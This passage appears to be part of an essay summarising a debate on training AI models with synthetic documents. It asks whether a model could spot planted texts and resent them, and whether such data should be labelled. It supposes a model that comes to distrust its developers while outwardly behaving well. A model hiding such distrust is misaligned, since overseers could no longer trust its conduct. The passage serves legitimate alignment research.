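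The author worries about how the model would interpret this. Its training data is full of stories about children who rebel when they discover that their parents have hidden the world from them. A model might see itself in that role and come to distrust its developers while appearing to behave well. The author prefers honest training data and offers Claude's constitution as an example because it sets out principles without trying to change what the model believes about the world.

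The argument relies partly on the experiment with reliable and unreliable tags. A reader replied that, in the later work on false claims, the apparent credibility of sources had little effect. The author answered that those experiments used about 20 million tokens, while alignment pretraining uses billions, and that claims that contradict basic knowledge did remain fragile. Neither experiment tested whether models can identify planted documents or would resent them.

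Another reader questioned the timing. To object to the documents, a model would have to understand its situation while reading them, or remember them in detail much later. By then it would have seen synthetic text made for many other purposes, so the reader asked why it would object to these documents in particular. The documents would also have already given later training a better starting point. The author replied that a model might store real and synthetic texts differently from the start and make sense of the difference only after it acquires a personality. An invented news report about an AI also makes claims about what happened in the world, unlike synthetic mathematics exercises.

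That distinction applies to some of the studies above more than to others. The scenario documents OpenAI used include news features about events that never happened. In its instructions for constitution documents, Anthropic forbids made-up facts about the world and asks for some documents that are neutral or critical. A blog post about a constitution that really exists is much less deceptive than a news feature about an invented event, even if a machine wrote the post.

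Both sides of the discussion supported telling models that the documents are synthetic and what they are for. The reader who proposed this doubted that it would make the documents less effective. A developer could test this by training two models on the same collection, one with such a label and one without. Developers could also repeat real documents that they expect to have a good influence, though there may not be enough of them.
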